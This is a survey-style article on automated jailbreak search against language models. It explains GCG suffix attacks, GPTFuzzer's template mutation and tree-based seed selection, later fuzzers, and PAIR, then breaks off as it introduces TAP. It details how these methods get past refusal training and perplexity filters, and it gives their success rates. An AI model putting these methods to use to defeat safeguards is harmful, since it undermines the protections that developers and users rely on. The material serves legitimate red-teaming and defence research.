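# Automated red-teaming of language models by genetic and tree search: GPTFuzzer, TAP and later systems

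## Attack generation as a search problem

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures and fix them. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the name to the United States military, which ran simulations in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats. For large language models, red-teaming mostly means writing inputs that lead a model to produce what its developer trained it to withhold. People did this by hand at first, and many still do. In automated red-teaming, a program sends an input, usually drafted by a second language model, then rates the reply and tries again. The two best-known methods, GPTFuzzer and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), date from late 2023. The field has grown fast, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of the literature up to August 2026, lists 116 distinct attacks and 63 defences.

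### How refusals arise and how they fail

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. They then train it to follow instructions, and finally to refuse some of them. To teach refusal, they show the model examples of good replies to harmful requests. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's replies and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

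OpenAI used to reward its models for complying fully with safe requests and refusing unsafe ones outright, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They illustrate the weakness of this approach with two questions to OpenAI's model o3 that asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to scoring the reply itself rather than the decision to comply or refuse. Each reply gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, so an unsafe reply earns nothing however useful it is. In OpenAI's tests, this made models safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on openly malicious ones.

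Training models to refuse well remains hard. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three open models. No method met all three goals: refusals that do not depend on a few fragile components inside the model, that preserve general ability, and that developers can correct with small edits. Harder training also makes models begin to refuse harmless requests, a side effect that *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) aims to reduce.

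A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified prompt *P′* to try to get an on-topic reply to a prompt *P* that the model would refuse. The reply need not be accurate. In a prompt injection, by contrast, a third party hides instructions in data that the model reads, such as an email, to turn the model against its user.

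Wei and colleagues also proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful ones, and an attacker can write a prompt that puts the two in conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns general skills from far more varied text than its safety training contains, so it may understand a request in an unusual encoding that its safety training did not cover. In the group's 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts. Both models are now retired, but researchers still use the two explanations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), for example, applies them to attacks that combine several techniques.

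### From hand-written attacks to machine-written ones

Ordinary users wrote the first jailbreaks and began sharing them on social media soon after ChatGPT's release. In one of the most popular, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), the user asked the model to play a character without restrictions. Many were jailbreak templates, reusable texts with a slot for any request.

Developers attack their own models to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, report that outside testers of the image generator DALL-E found a class of prompts, "visual synonyms", that got sexual content past the existing filters. OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. At Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks for other researchers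 to study.

Skilled human testers are slow and expensive, however. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) add in *GPTFUZZER* that they overlook things and cannot start afresh for every new version of every model. In its account of GPT-Red, an internal attacker model it disclosed in July 2026, OpenAI says that human exercises do not produce attacks in the volume and variety needed to train a more robust model. Human testing has still continued alongside automated testing. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan relaunched a public contest with $300,000 in prizes for breaking leading models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

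The idea of using one language model to attack another goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which tested a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. One model wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier trained to recognise offensive text flagged the bad answers. Out of 500,000 questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply, which gave 18,444 failures without anyone writing a question by hand. These first questions were sampled independently, so the result of one had no effect on the next. Perez and colleagues then turned the sampling into a search by feeding the failures back to the question-writing model so that it would produce more like them.

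### The problem stated

Let *g* be the attacker's goal, Target the model under test, and Judge a person or program that rates from 0 to 1 how fully a reply meets the goal. The attacker looks for the text *P\** that solves

$$P^{*} = \underset{P}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \operatorname{Judge}(g,\ \operatorname{Target}(P)) \quad \text{using at most } Q \text{ queries.}$$

The goal is to find, among all possible texts, the one whose reply scores highest, without sending the target more than *Q* inputs. A language model may answer the same text differently each time, so stricter versions of the problem maximise the expected score. An attacker who wants one text to work for many requests maximises the average score over those requests. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) poses the problem this way for system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. *REPRO*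 (2026) also requires a good attack to work in several deployment settings, avoid obvious signs that would trigger a filter, and be short.

The judge limits how good a search can be. If the judge rates a harmless reply highly, the search will produce more replies like it, and if the judge misses a kind of harm, the search will miss it too. Perez and colleagues therefore recommended that people or other classifiers check what a flawed classifier finds.

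The number *Q* is the query budget. Computer vision researchers usually limit how much an attacker can change an image, because it should still look normal to a person. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) argue in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that this kind of limit makes little sense for chatbots, because nobody inspects their inputs, and that the realistic limit is how many times the attacker can run the model.

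Researchers report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an attack. If a program sends 100 inputs for each of ten goals and two succeed for each goal, its ASR is 2% when every input is counted as an attack and 100% when every goal is.

Attackers also differ in what they can see, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute anything from them. The other two levels are both black-box. In the first, the attacker can send inputs and receives the output along with the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens. In the second, the attacker receives only the finished text, roughly as someone using a commercial chatbot does.

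### Why the search is hard

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>90</sup> different strings of 20 tokens, so trying every candidate is impossible.

Text is also discrete, so a program can't change a word very slightly and see whether the score goes up, as it can with the brightness of a pixel. Even small edits can have large and unpredictable effects. One attack that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 stopped working when they replaced its opening phrase with a plain greeting.

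Finally, a black-box attacker has no gradient, which is a list of slopes showing which way to move each number in the input to raise the score. Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters. Without them, the attacker knows only how well the texts already sent have scored.

### Search with a gradient

The first automatic method to break safety-trained models reliably got round the last difficulty by assuming white-box access. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, called it Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It leaves the user's request as it is and appends a suffix, a short string of tokens that the program is free to change. The program does not need a judge while it searches. It minimises the quantity

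$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y^{*} \mid x),$$

where *x* is the request with its suffix and *y\** is an opening phrase that agrees to help. The lower the value, the likelier the model is to begin by agreeing, and a model that has begun that way tends to carry on.

At each step, the program uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens are likely to lower the loss at each position in the suffix. The estimate is rough because gradients describe small, continuous changes, and swapping a token is a large, discrete one. The program therefore runs the model on a random batch of these single-token swaps to compute the actual loss for each, and keeps the best one. A typical run for a 20-token suffix takes 500 steps with 512 trials each, or about 256,000 evaluations.

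GCG elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, an open model. Suffixes that Zou and colleagues had optimised on open models also worked on commercial models whose parameters they could not see, an effect known as transfer. In mid-2023, these suffixes succeeded on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on 2.1% of requests to Claude. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues still judged gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommended methods that work directly on text.

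Another flaw of the suffixes was that they looked like gibberish. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and a filter can reject any input above a threshold. Jain and colleagues tried this on five open models and caught nearly every GCG prompt. When they changed the optimiser's objective to favour fluent text as well, the attack soon did no better than the request alone. The filter also flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions. A Google test reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) confirmed that perplexity filtering does little against attacks in normal prose. An attacker who wants to get past such a filter, and has no access to the model's parameters, needs a search that produces readable text.

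### One loop, several attackers

Most attacks that adapt to their target follow what Nasr and colleagues describe as a four-step loop, which proposes candidates, scores them, selects the promising ones, and updates whatever produces the next batch. GCG, which uses gradients to propose candidates, fits this description, as do attacks that seem to have little in common.

| Attacker | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
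|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester | Writes a text or edits an old one | Reads the reply or runs an automatic judge | Picks the most promising attempts | Rethinks the approach |
| Genetic algorithm | Alters one stored text or combines two | Uses the judge's rating as fitness | Keeps the fittest texts | Builds the next population from them |
| Tree search | Writes several variants of each surviving text | Rates every variant | Prunes the weak branches | Branches again from what remains |
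| Trained attacker | Samples texts from a language model | Turns the judge's rating into a reward | Gives most weight to high-reward texts | Adjusts the attacker model's parameters |

In a harmless example, a target model holds a dummy password and is instructed to keep it secret. A judge rates each reply from 1 to 10 by how much of the password it reveals. Four initial prompts score 1, 1, 2 and 4. The program keeps the two highest-scoring prompts and passes them, with the target's replies, to a language model that writes four new ones, which score 1, 3, 5 and 6. The scores show progress even though no reply has revealed the whole password. If the judge had answered only yes or no, all eight prompts would have received a "no", and the program would have had no basis for choosing among them. Nasr and colleagues therefore gave their own search program graded scores and the text of the replies,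 because with only a yes or no the search is close to random guessing.

A genetic algorithm maintains a population of candidates and gives each a fitness, here the judge's score. It keeps the fitter ones and produces offspring from them, either by mutation, which changes one candidate, or by crossover, which combines parts of two. Average fitness tends to rise over many generations. Random changes to letters or words would mostly yield nonsense, so recent programs use a language model to rewrite the candidates, which keeps the offspring fluent.

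Tree search starts from one text and writes several variants of it, then several variants of each of those. With three variants per text and eight levels, there are 9,840 texts to try. A program that keeps only the five best texts at each level tries 102. This pruning relies on the ratings, and it may discard a low-scoring text that would have produced a successful attack two levels later. TAP is a search of this kind. It grew out of PAIR, a method in which a language model repeatedly revises a single line of attack.

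Fuzzing is a software testing method that Miller and colleagues introduced in 1990, when they fed random input to standard Unix programs to see which would crash. Later fuzzers start with a pool of inputs, called seeds, then choose one, mutate it and run the program on the result. If the program crashes or takes a new path through its code, the mutated input joins the pool. Yu and colleagues applied this procedure to language models, with jailbreak templates as the seeds. Because a chatbot does not crash, a judge has to decide whether to add each mutated template to the pool.

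All of these methods must divide a limited number of queries between trying new candidates (exploration) and working on those that have already done well (exploitation). The usual analogy is a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds, who may miss a better machine by staying with the first one that pays, but wastes money on bad machines by trying them all equally. In red-teaming, too much exploitation can lead the search to keep finding the same flaw. After reinforcement learning, Perez and colleagues' question-writing model drew offensive replies over 40% of the time, up from 3.7%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Milder settings drew fewer offensive replies but produced more varied questions. GPTFuzzer's rule for choosing which template to mutate next is meant to balance exploration and exploitation.

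## GPTFuzzer: mutating and selecting jailbreak templates

When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, in June 2023, many of the jailbreak templates that users had shared online stopped working. Yu and colleagues tested 77 of these templates on the March and June versions with the same 100 harmful questions. The number of templates that worked for the average question fell from about 52 to about 22, and the success rates of seven templates fell by more than 90 percentage points. But when the researchers added text to the start of a template that had stopped working, it worked on the June version too.

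GPTFuzzer, released in September 2023, automates this kind of repair. It needs only black-box access to the target. Its design follows AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a popular software fuzzer, and it produces a collection of new templates.

### The loop

The search starts with a pool of seeds, the 77 human-written templates that Yu and colleagues picked from an existing collection. They left out templates that a person would have to rewrite for each question, and they condensed multi-message templates into a single message so that each test would take only one query.

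Each iteration has six steps:

1. The program selects a template from the pool.
2. A language model mutates it into a new template.
3. The program inserts a harmful question into the new template's slot.
4. It sends the resulting text to the target.
5. A judge labels the reply as a jailbreak or a refusal.
6. If the attack succeeded, the new template joins the pool. Otherwise the program discards it.

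The loop continues until the query budget runs out or the program meets another stopping condition, such as a first success.

The program can work on one question or on many. With one question, a new template gets a reward of 1 if the judge labels the reply a jailbreak and 0 if it doesn't. With 100 questions, the program tries the template on all of them, using 100 queries, and the reward is the fraction that succeed. The program adds any template with a reward above 0 to the pool.

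### Mutation by a language model

GPTFuzzer uses ChatGPT to rewrite the templates, choosing at random among five mutation operators. It sets ChatGPT's temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choice, to 1.0 so that the same instruction applied to the same template gives a different result each time.

| Operator | What ChatGPT does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Writes a new template in the same style with a different story or scenario | Adds variety to the pool |
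| Crossover | Blends two templates into one | Adds variety and may combine the strengths of both |
| Expand | Adds new material at the beginning | Varies a template while keeping its original text |
| Shorten | Condenses the template and keeps its meaning | Keeps the prompt within the target's input limit |
| Rephrase | Rewords every sentence and keeps its meaning | Produces small variations that may draw a different reply |

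Expand adds text only at the beginning of a template because most of the language models tested were poor at inserting it throughout. The researchers tried an operator that did this and rated the results by hand from 0 to 3. GPT-4 averaged 1.96, while ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2 all scored below 0.25. On the other five operators, ChatGPT did almost as well as GPT-4 in about a third of the time, so they chose ChatGPT and used the simpler Expand operator.

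### Choosing which template to mutate

The simplest ways to choose a seed are at random or in turn. Both spread the effort evenly, so a program that uses them spends many of its queries on weak templates. A better rule is the upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard solution to the slot-machine problem. It gives each seed a score and selects the highest:

$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

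Here *r̄* is the seed's average reward so far, *N* is the total number of iterations, and *n* is the number of times the program has selected this seed. The first term favours seeds that have done well, and the second favours seeds with few trials, because their averages are less reliable. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. Yu and colleagues do not give its value in the 2023 paper, but the reimplementation in PandaGuard's source code uses 0.5 by default.

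Suppose *c* is 0.5 and the program has run for 100 iterations. Seed A has an average reward of 0.6 after 40 selections, and seed B has an average of 0.2 after three.

$$\text{A: } 0.6 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{9.21}{41}} = 0.84 \qquad \text{B: } 0.2 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{9.21}{4}} = 0.96$$

The program selects B, although A's average is three times as high. If B keeps averaging 0.2, its score falls to 0.82 after two more selections and the program returns to A. With *c* at 0.1, A would have scored 0.65 and B only 0.35, so the program would have taken much longer to try B again.

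With UCB, the program keeps returning to a seed that succeeds early, and the pool fills up with close variants of one template. Yu and colleagues therefore arranged the templates in a tree and searched it with a version of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which estimates how promising each branch is from the results of earlier trials. *AlphaFuzz* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) had already applied MCTS in software testing, treating the choice of seeds as a planning problem under uncertainty.

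In GPTFuzzer's tree, the 77 original templates are children of a common root, and each successful mutant is a child of the template it came from. To choose a seed, the program starts at the root and moves to the child with the highest score, then to that template's highest-scoring child, and so on. It calculates the score with the UCB formula, where *N* is the parent's number of visits and *n* is the child's. In ordinary MCTS, the program stops only at a leaf, a template with no children. It mutates the leaf, then uses the reward to update the running average of every template along the path.

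Ordinary MCTS selects only leaves of the tree, so once a template had produced a successful mutant, the program would never mutate it again, even if it could have produced many more. The researchers' version, MCTS-Explore, fixes this by stopping early with probability *p* at each step down the tree and mutating the template it has reached. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, sets *p* to 0.1. If three templates lie above a leaf, the program then reaches the leaf 73% of the time and otherwise mutates one of the three.

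The other problem is that a success raises the average of every ancestor, which draws the program back to the same branch. The branch gets deeper while others go unexplored. MCTS-Explore therefore reduces the reward for successes on long paths:

$$\text{adjusted reward} = \max(\text{reward} - \alpha \ell,\ \beta)$$

Here *ℓ* is the number of nodes on the path, including the root, *α* is the penalty for each node, and *β* is the minimum reward for a successful mutant. In the 2024 version, *α* is 0.1 and *β* is 0.2. A template that works on 70% of the questions earns 0.4 at the end of a three-node path. At the end of a six-node path, the penalty would reduce its reward to 0.1, so it earns the minimum of 0.2. Without the minimum, a successful attack deep in the tree could earn zero or a negative reward. Mutants that fail on every question still earn 0.

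### The judge

The judge evaluates every reply, so it has to be fast, cheap and accurate. Yu and colleagues sorted replies into four kinds. In a full refusal, the model declines. In a partial refusal, it plays the role set by the template but withholds the forbidden content. In partial compliance, it gives the content with a warning or disclaimer, and in full compliance it gives the content without one. The judge counts both kinds of compliance as success because a warning does not remove the harmful content.

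To build its judge, GPTFuzzer combined the 77 templates with 100 questions and sent the 7,700 prompts to ChatGPT. Four researchers labelled the replies by hand in about three days and voted on the ambiguous cases. GPTFuzzer then trained RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, to reproduce the labels. The training set was 80% of the replies, and the test set was the other 20%, which came from different questions.

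| Judge | Accuracy | Jailbreaks caught | Refusals wrongly flagged | Time for 1,540 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching common refusal phrases | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% | Under 1 second |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 min 21 s |
| ChatGPT | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 min 15 s |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% | 1 h 27 min |
| Trained RoBERTa | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 s |

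The moderation service missed most jailbreaks, possibly because instructions for a crime can be harmful without containing a single offensive word.

The 96% figure comes from a test that favoured the trained classifier. The test questions were new, but the replies came from the same target model and the same 77 templates as the training data, and the same people labelled them. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had only a written description of the labelling rules. During the search, the classifier had to judge replies that were prompted by new templates and often came from other models.

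### Results on Llama 2

Yu and colleagues report two success rates. Top-1 is the share of questions on which the best template succeeds. Top-5 is the share on which at least one of the five best templates succeeds.

Fuzzing had little room to improve results on ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B, an open model, because the best human-written template already worked on 99% of the questions for each, and the five best together worked on all of them. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained more heavily to refuse, was much harder to jailbreak. The best human-written template worked on 20% of the questions, and the five best together worked on 47%. All 77 templates together worked on only 54 of the 100 questions, and 47 of the templates never worked.

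The researchers then ran GPTFuzzer separately on each of the remaining 46 questions, with up to 500 queries per question. They also ran it on all 100 questions together with a total of 50,000 queries, enough to test 500 new templates on every question. They repeated both experiments with four sets of starting templates.

| Starting templates | Resistant questions solved | Average queries | Top-1, all questions | Top-5, all questions |
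|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 177.5 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked on Llama 2 at least once | 45 of 46 | 105.6 | 47% | 90% |
| The five best | 46 of 46 | 22.5 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 358.9 | 53% | 93% |

In the single-question experiment, GPTFuzzer needed far fewer queries when it started from good templates. With the five best templates, it solved every question in an average of 22.5 queries. With templates that had never worked, it solved fewer than half of the questions. The researchers suggest it could still solve some because these templates contain useful techniques, but are too weak on their own or use wording that developers have already trained the model to resist. In another test, GPTFuzzer started from the three templates that had never worked on ChatGPT and produced one that worked on all 100 questions.

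The choice of seeds made much less difference with 50,000 queries. The top-1 rates ranged from 47% to 60%, with no clear relation to the quality of the seeds, and some of that spread is probably chance. The 2023 paper gives only one figure for each setting, but the 2024 version reports five runs of a similar experiment, in which the top-1 rate on Llama 2 had a standard deviation of three percentage points.

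The top-1 rates are probably also a little too high. The program picked the best template by its results on the same 100 questions used to report its success rate, and the best of hundreds of templates will owe some of its lead to luck.

False alarms by the judge could have inflated the single-question results much more, because the program stops at the first reply that the judge labels a jailbreak. But the judge must have made far fewer errors on Llama 2's refusals than on ChatGPT's. If it had flagged 2.7% of refusals at random, as its test results might suggest, nearly every search of 500 queries would have ended in a false success. With the templates that had never worked, the search still failed on 25 questions after all 500 queries. A few of the reported successes may still be false.

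For a harder test in the 2024 version, Yu and colleagues sampled questions until they had 100 that none of the 77 templates could solve on either Llama-2-7B-Chat or a newer GPT-3.5 Turbo, then ran the fuzzer on each with a limit of 500 queries. Over five runs, it solved an average of about 97 questions on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 90 on Llama 2. Each question took about 225 queries and cost roughly five cents on GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with about 345 queries and six cents on Llama 2. With 50,000 queries for all the questions together, the best template solved 89% of them on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 58% on Llama 2.

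### What "surpassing human-crafted templates" means

The abstract of the 2023 paper describes GPTFuzzer's templates as surpassing human-crafted ones, but the experiment compared them with 77 fixed texts and included no human attackers. The texts came from a study of ChatGPT jailbreaks published in May 2023, two months before Meta released Llama 2, so their writers could not have tested them on that model or revised them in response to its replies. GPTFuzzer could send Llama 2 tens of thousands of inputs and build on whatever worked.

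The result therefore shows that old templates do much better against a new model when they are automatically adapted to it. It does not show how GPTFuzzer would compare with a skilled person who spent a few hours attacking Llama 2. On ChatGPT, where the original templates already worked well, GPTFuzzer could improve on the best of them by only one percentage point.

The 2024 test makes the gap look even larger, because the human templates start from 0%. They start there because the researchers kept only questions on which every template had failed, to show that the fuzzer did not depend on templates that already worked. The test does show this, but the 0% does not measure how good human attackers are.

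Fixed templates have since become even less effective. Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronFuzz*, started from 64 public templates, none of which worked on any of 100 questions put to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. LLM-Fuzzer still found a working template for 48 of the questions.

### Transfer to other models

An attacker who sends thousands of queries to a commercial model may be noticed, so Yu and colleagues also looked for templates that would work on models the search had never queried. They ran GPTFuzzer against ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B at the same time. Testing each new template took 300 queries, 100 per model, out of a limit of 80,000. The program kept a template only if it succeeded at least once on each of the three models, which discouraged templates that relied on a quirk of one model.

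The researchers then tried the five best templates on 100 new questions and nine more models. The top-5 rate was above 90% on Anthropic's Claude 2, about 95% on Google's PaLM 2 and around 80% on the largest Llama 2 model. It was just over 60% on GPT-4 and on Google's Bard. These results date from 2023, and the companies have since retired the commercial models.

The unmodified human templates came second on the commercial models, ahead of the suffixes from GCG, the gradient-based attack. Another baseline, Masterkey, used ChatGPT to rewrite the best human template five times without feedback from the target, and did about as well as the original templates. Yu and colleagues conclude that rewriting helps little unless the target's replies guide it. This is plausible, but Masterkey had only five attempts and GPTFuzzer had hundreds, so the comparison can't show whether feedback or the number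 of attempts made the difference.

The researchers repeated the transfer test for the 2024 version with a budget of 150,000 queries, and the top-5 rate was again above 80% on several models, including Claude 1 and PaLM 2. The templates did worst on Gemini 1.0, the newest of Google's commercial models tested. The researchers thought Google had probably red-teamed it extensively before release.

### Which parts of the method matter

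To find out what each part contributes, Yu and colleagues repeated the 50,000-query experiment on Llama 2, changing one part at a time. In 2023 they ran the program with a single mutation operator, and in 2024 they removed one operator and kept the other four. The table gives top-1 rates.

| Operator | Used alone (2023) | Removed (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | 37% | 54.4% |
| Crossover | 47% | 52.4% |
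| Expand | 39% | 51.4% |
| Shorten | 23% | 55.3% |
| Rephrase | 32% | 55.6% |
| Full program, for comparison | 60% | 57.8% |

Every operator did much worse alone than all five did together. Removing any one of them lowered the success rate by only two to six points, and with a standard deviation of three points, the smaller drops could be chance. A varied set of operators seems to matter more than any single operator. Crossover and expand look the most useful on both measures, and each produced about a quarter of the generated templates. Both tend to make templates longer, and the researchers suggest that safety-trained models may be more vulnerable to long templates, though they did not test this. Shorten, used alone, barely improved on the 20% that the best human template reached without fuzzing.

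The rule for choosing seeds also made a large difference. In the 2023 results, the top-1 rate was 29% when the program took the seeds in turn, 37% when it chose at random, 55% with UCB and 60% with MCTS-Explore. Most of the gain came from favouring templates that had already done well, which UCB does with a simple formula. In the five-run averages from 2024, ordinary MCTS reached 50%, UCB 54% and MCTS-Explore 58%. Tree search therefore beat UCB only with the researchers' two changes, and then by about four points.

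Results stayed fairly stable for *α* from 0.1 to 0.5, *p* from 0.1 to 0.3 and *β* from 0 to 0.5.

### Limits and later fuzzers

Yu and colleagues list several limits of their method. GPTFuzzer starts from human-written templates, so the ones it generates often share their expressions and structure, and it seldom discovers a new kind of attack. It never rewrites the harmful question, so a simple keyword filter might catch the prompt however good the template is. The judge makes mistakes, mostly on replies that people also find hard to classify. The method also needs so many queries that a provider might notice and block the attacker. The 2023 experiments used more than 300 million ChatGPT tokens.

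Later fuzzers have tried to remove these limits one by one. Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed *TurboFuzzLLM* to use fewer queries. They wanted to use GPTFuzzer at Amazon Web Services to produce attacks for testing and improving defences, but found that it wasted many of its queries. It tried every new template on every question, however badly the template was doing, so 4,000 queries on 200 questions would test only 20 templates. Its successful templates also tended to work on the same easy questions.

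TurboFuzzLLM abandons a template after it fails on a run of 20 questions, 10% of the set, instead of trying all 200. It also adds five mutations, some of which show the mutating model examples of successful templates to imitate, and it learns which mutation tends to work best on the descendants of each original template. It jailbroke GPT-4o on 98% of the questions within 4,000 queries, compared with 28% for GPTFuzzer using the same judge and mutating model.

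When Goel and colleagues removed the early exit, the success rate on GPT-4o dropped from 98% to 31%. It dropped to 54% without the new mutations and to 76% with GPTFuzzer's old selection rules. On a small budget, giving up on bad templates sooner helped most, and the choice of template to mutate mattered less. On each of six models, the templates also worked on at least 95% of 100 new questions without further fuzzing. Other fuzzers, including *JBFuzz* (2025) and *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026), also aim to make the search more efficient.

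*PAPILLON* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed the dependence on human templates by starting with an empty pool. The preprint, *Papillon* (2024), describes a preliminary phase in which the program makes a few attempts at each question, for example five. Questions it solves at this stage drop out, which saves queries for the harder ones. A language model then writes and mutates prompts to suit each remaining question, and the program keeps them short and fluent. Short prompts are cheaper because providers charge by length, and fluent ones pass perplexity filters. In the preprint's tests, the method succeeded on more than 80% of questions with GPT-4, and on more than 78% with prompts of only 100 tokens.

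Papillon also has a stricter judge. A RoBERTa classifier first checks whether the reply contains illegal content, and ChatGPT then checks whether it answers the question. A classifier that looks only for harmful content could count a reply as a success even if it was unrelated to the request.

Xu and colleagues' NeuronFuzz instead changes the feedback used in the search. GPTFuzzer's judge gives only a yes or no for each reply, which provides little guidance when a model refuses almost everything. During the search, NeuronFuzz replaces the judge with a simple classifier trained on the activity of neurons that reliably distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifier gives each input an alarm score between 0 and 1. In tests on five open models, successful jailbreaks had much lower alarm scores than failed ones, averaging 0.56 against 0.94 on DeepSeek-R1-14B, for example.

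NeuronFuzz keeps MCTS-Explore as its selection rule but rewards templates for lowering the alarm score. This score is available as soon as the target model has read the input, so the target only has to write a reply for a final check. NeuronFuzz needed one reply for each question it solved, while LLM-Fuzzer needed between 180 and 304. On GPT-OSS-20B, NeuronFuzz found a working template for 96% of questions.

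This approach requires white-box access, but the templates transfer to other models. Xu and colleagues optimised them on open models, then tested them unchanged on Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.5 and four other models, all accessed through commercial interfaces. A single template succeeded on 44% of questions on average, and the five best together succeeded on 60%.

Other researchers have kept the fuzzing loop and changed what it mutates. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) leaves the user's text unchanged and mutates the chat template, the markup that shows where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Anyone running an open model can edit this markup freely. In *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026), each candidate is a combination of strategies from a stored collection, encoded as a list of ones and zeros. The program turns the list into a plan for a whole conversation, carries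 it out, and uses the judge's highest severity score as the candidate's fitness. The search starts from earlier requests that resemble the current one.

Fuzzers that mutate the request itself must preserve its meaning. GPTFuzzer avoids this problem by changing only the template and inserting the question word for word. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LEST, a program that mutates 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. Repeated mutation can change a prompt's intent, make its language unnatural or produce near-duplicates, so LEST adds a mutant to the pool only if it passes automatic checks. LEST then applies stricter criteria to select prompts for the final test.

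## TAP: refining a request along a pruned tree

Unlike GPTFuzzer, TAP rewrites the request itself. A language model rewords one request at a time until the target complies or the budget runs out. TAP doesn't need a collection of human-written jailbreaks to start from, but it has to check that each new version still asks for the same thing.

### PAIR: a single line of attack

PAIR, the method that TAP extends, is short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, set one language model to attack another in four steps:

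1. The attacker model receives the goal and writes a prompt.
2. The program sends the prompt to the target.
3. A judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak.
4. If it is, the program stops. If not, it adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker writes a new prompt.

The attacker's input includes every earlier prompt, reply and score. The target receives only the current prompt, so its earlier refusals don't affect its next reply. Before each new prompt, the attacker writes a few sentences about what went wrong with the last one. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-13B, an open model, dropped from 93% to 87% without this assessment, and to 76% when they instead removed the sample attacks from the attacker's instructions.

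With a fixed query budget, PAIR can run more conversations, called streams, or longer ones. Most jailbreaks came on the first or second try, with diminishing returns after that. In streams of more than 50 rounds, the attacker got stuck repeating itself. PAIR therefore uses 30 streams of three rounds each, or at most 90 queries per request.

PAIR was tested on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, with Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard as the judge. On a sample of replies labelled by three experts, Llama Guard flagged 7% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks and missed 47% of the actual jailbreaks, so PAIR's measured success rates are probably too low. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests with Vicuna-13B, 73% with Gemini Pro, 51% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 48% with GPT-4. It rarely worked on the models with the heaviest safety training, succeeding on 4% of requests with Llama-2-7B,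 3% with Claude Instant 1.2 and none with Claude 2.1.

PAIR jailbroke Vicuna in 34 seconds for about 3 cents on average, while GCG, the gradient-based attack, needed nearly two hours on a high-end graphics processor. Because PAIR's prompts are ordinary prose, a perplexity filter that stops nearly all of GCG's prompts lowered PAIR's success rate on Vicuna only from 88% to 81%.

### TAP's four steps

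Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues found in *Tree of Attacks* (2023) that PAIR wasted queries in two ways. Its streams all begin with the same instructions, so many opening prompts used nearly identical strategies. Most of the attacker's prompts were also off-topic, meaning they no longer asked for what the goal required. If the goal is to make a model reveal a dummy password, for example, a prompt about storing passwords safely may get a helpful answer but can't succeed.

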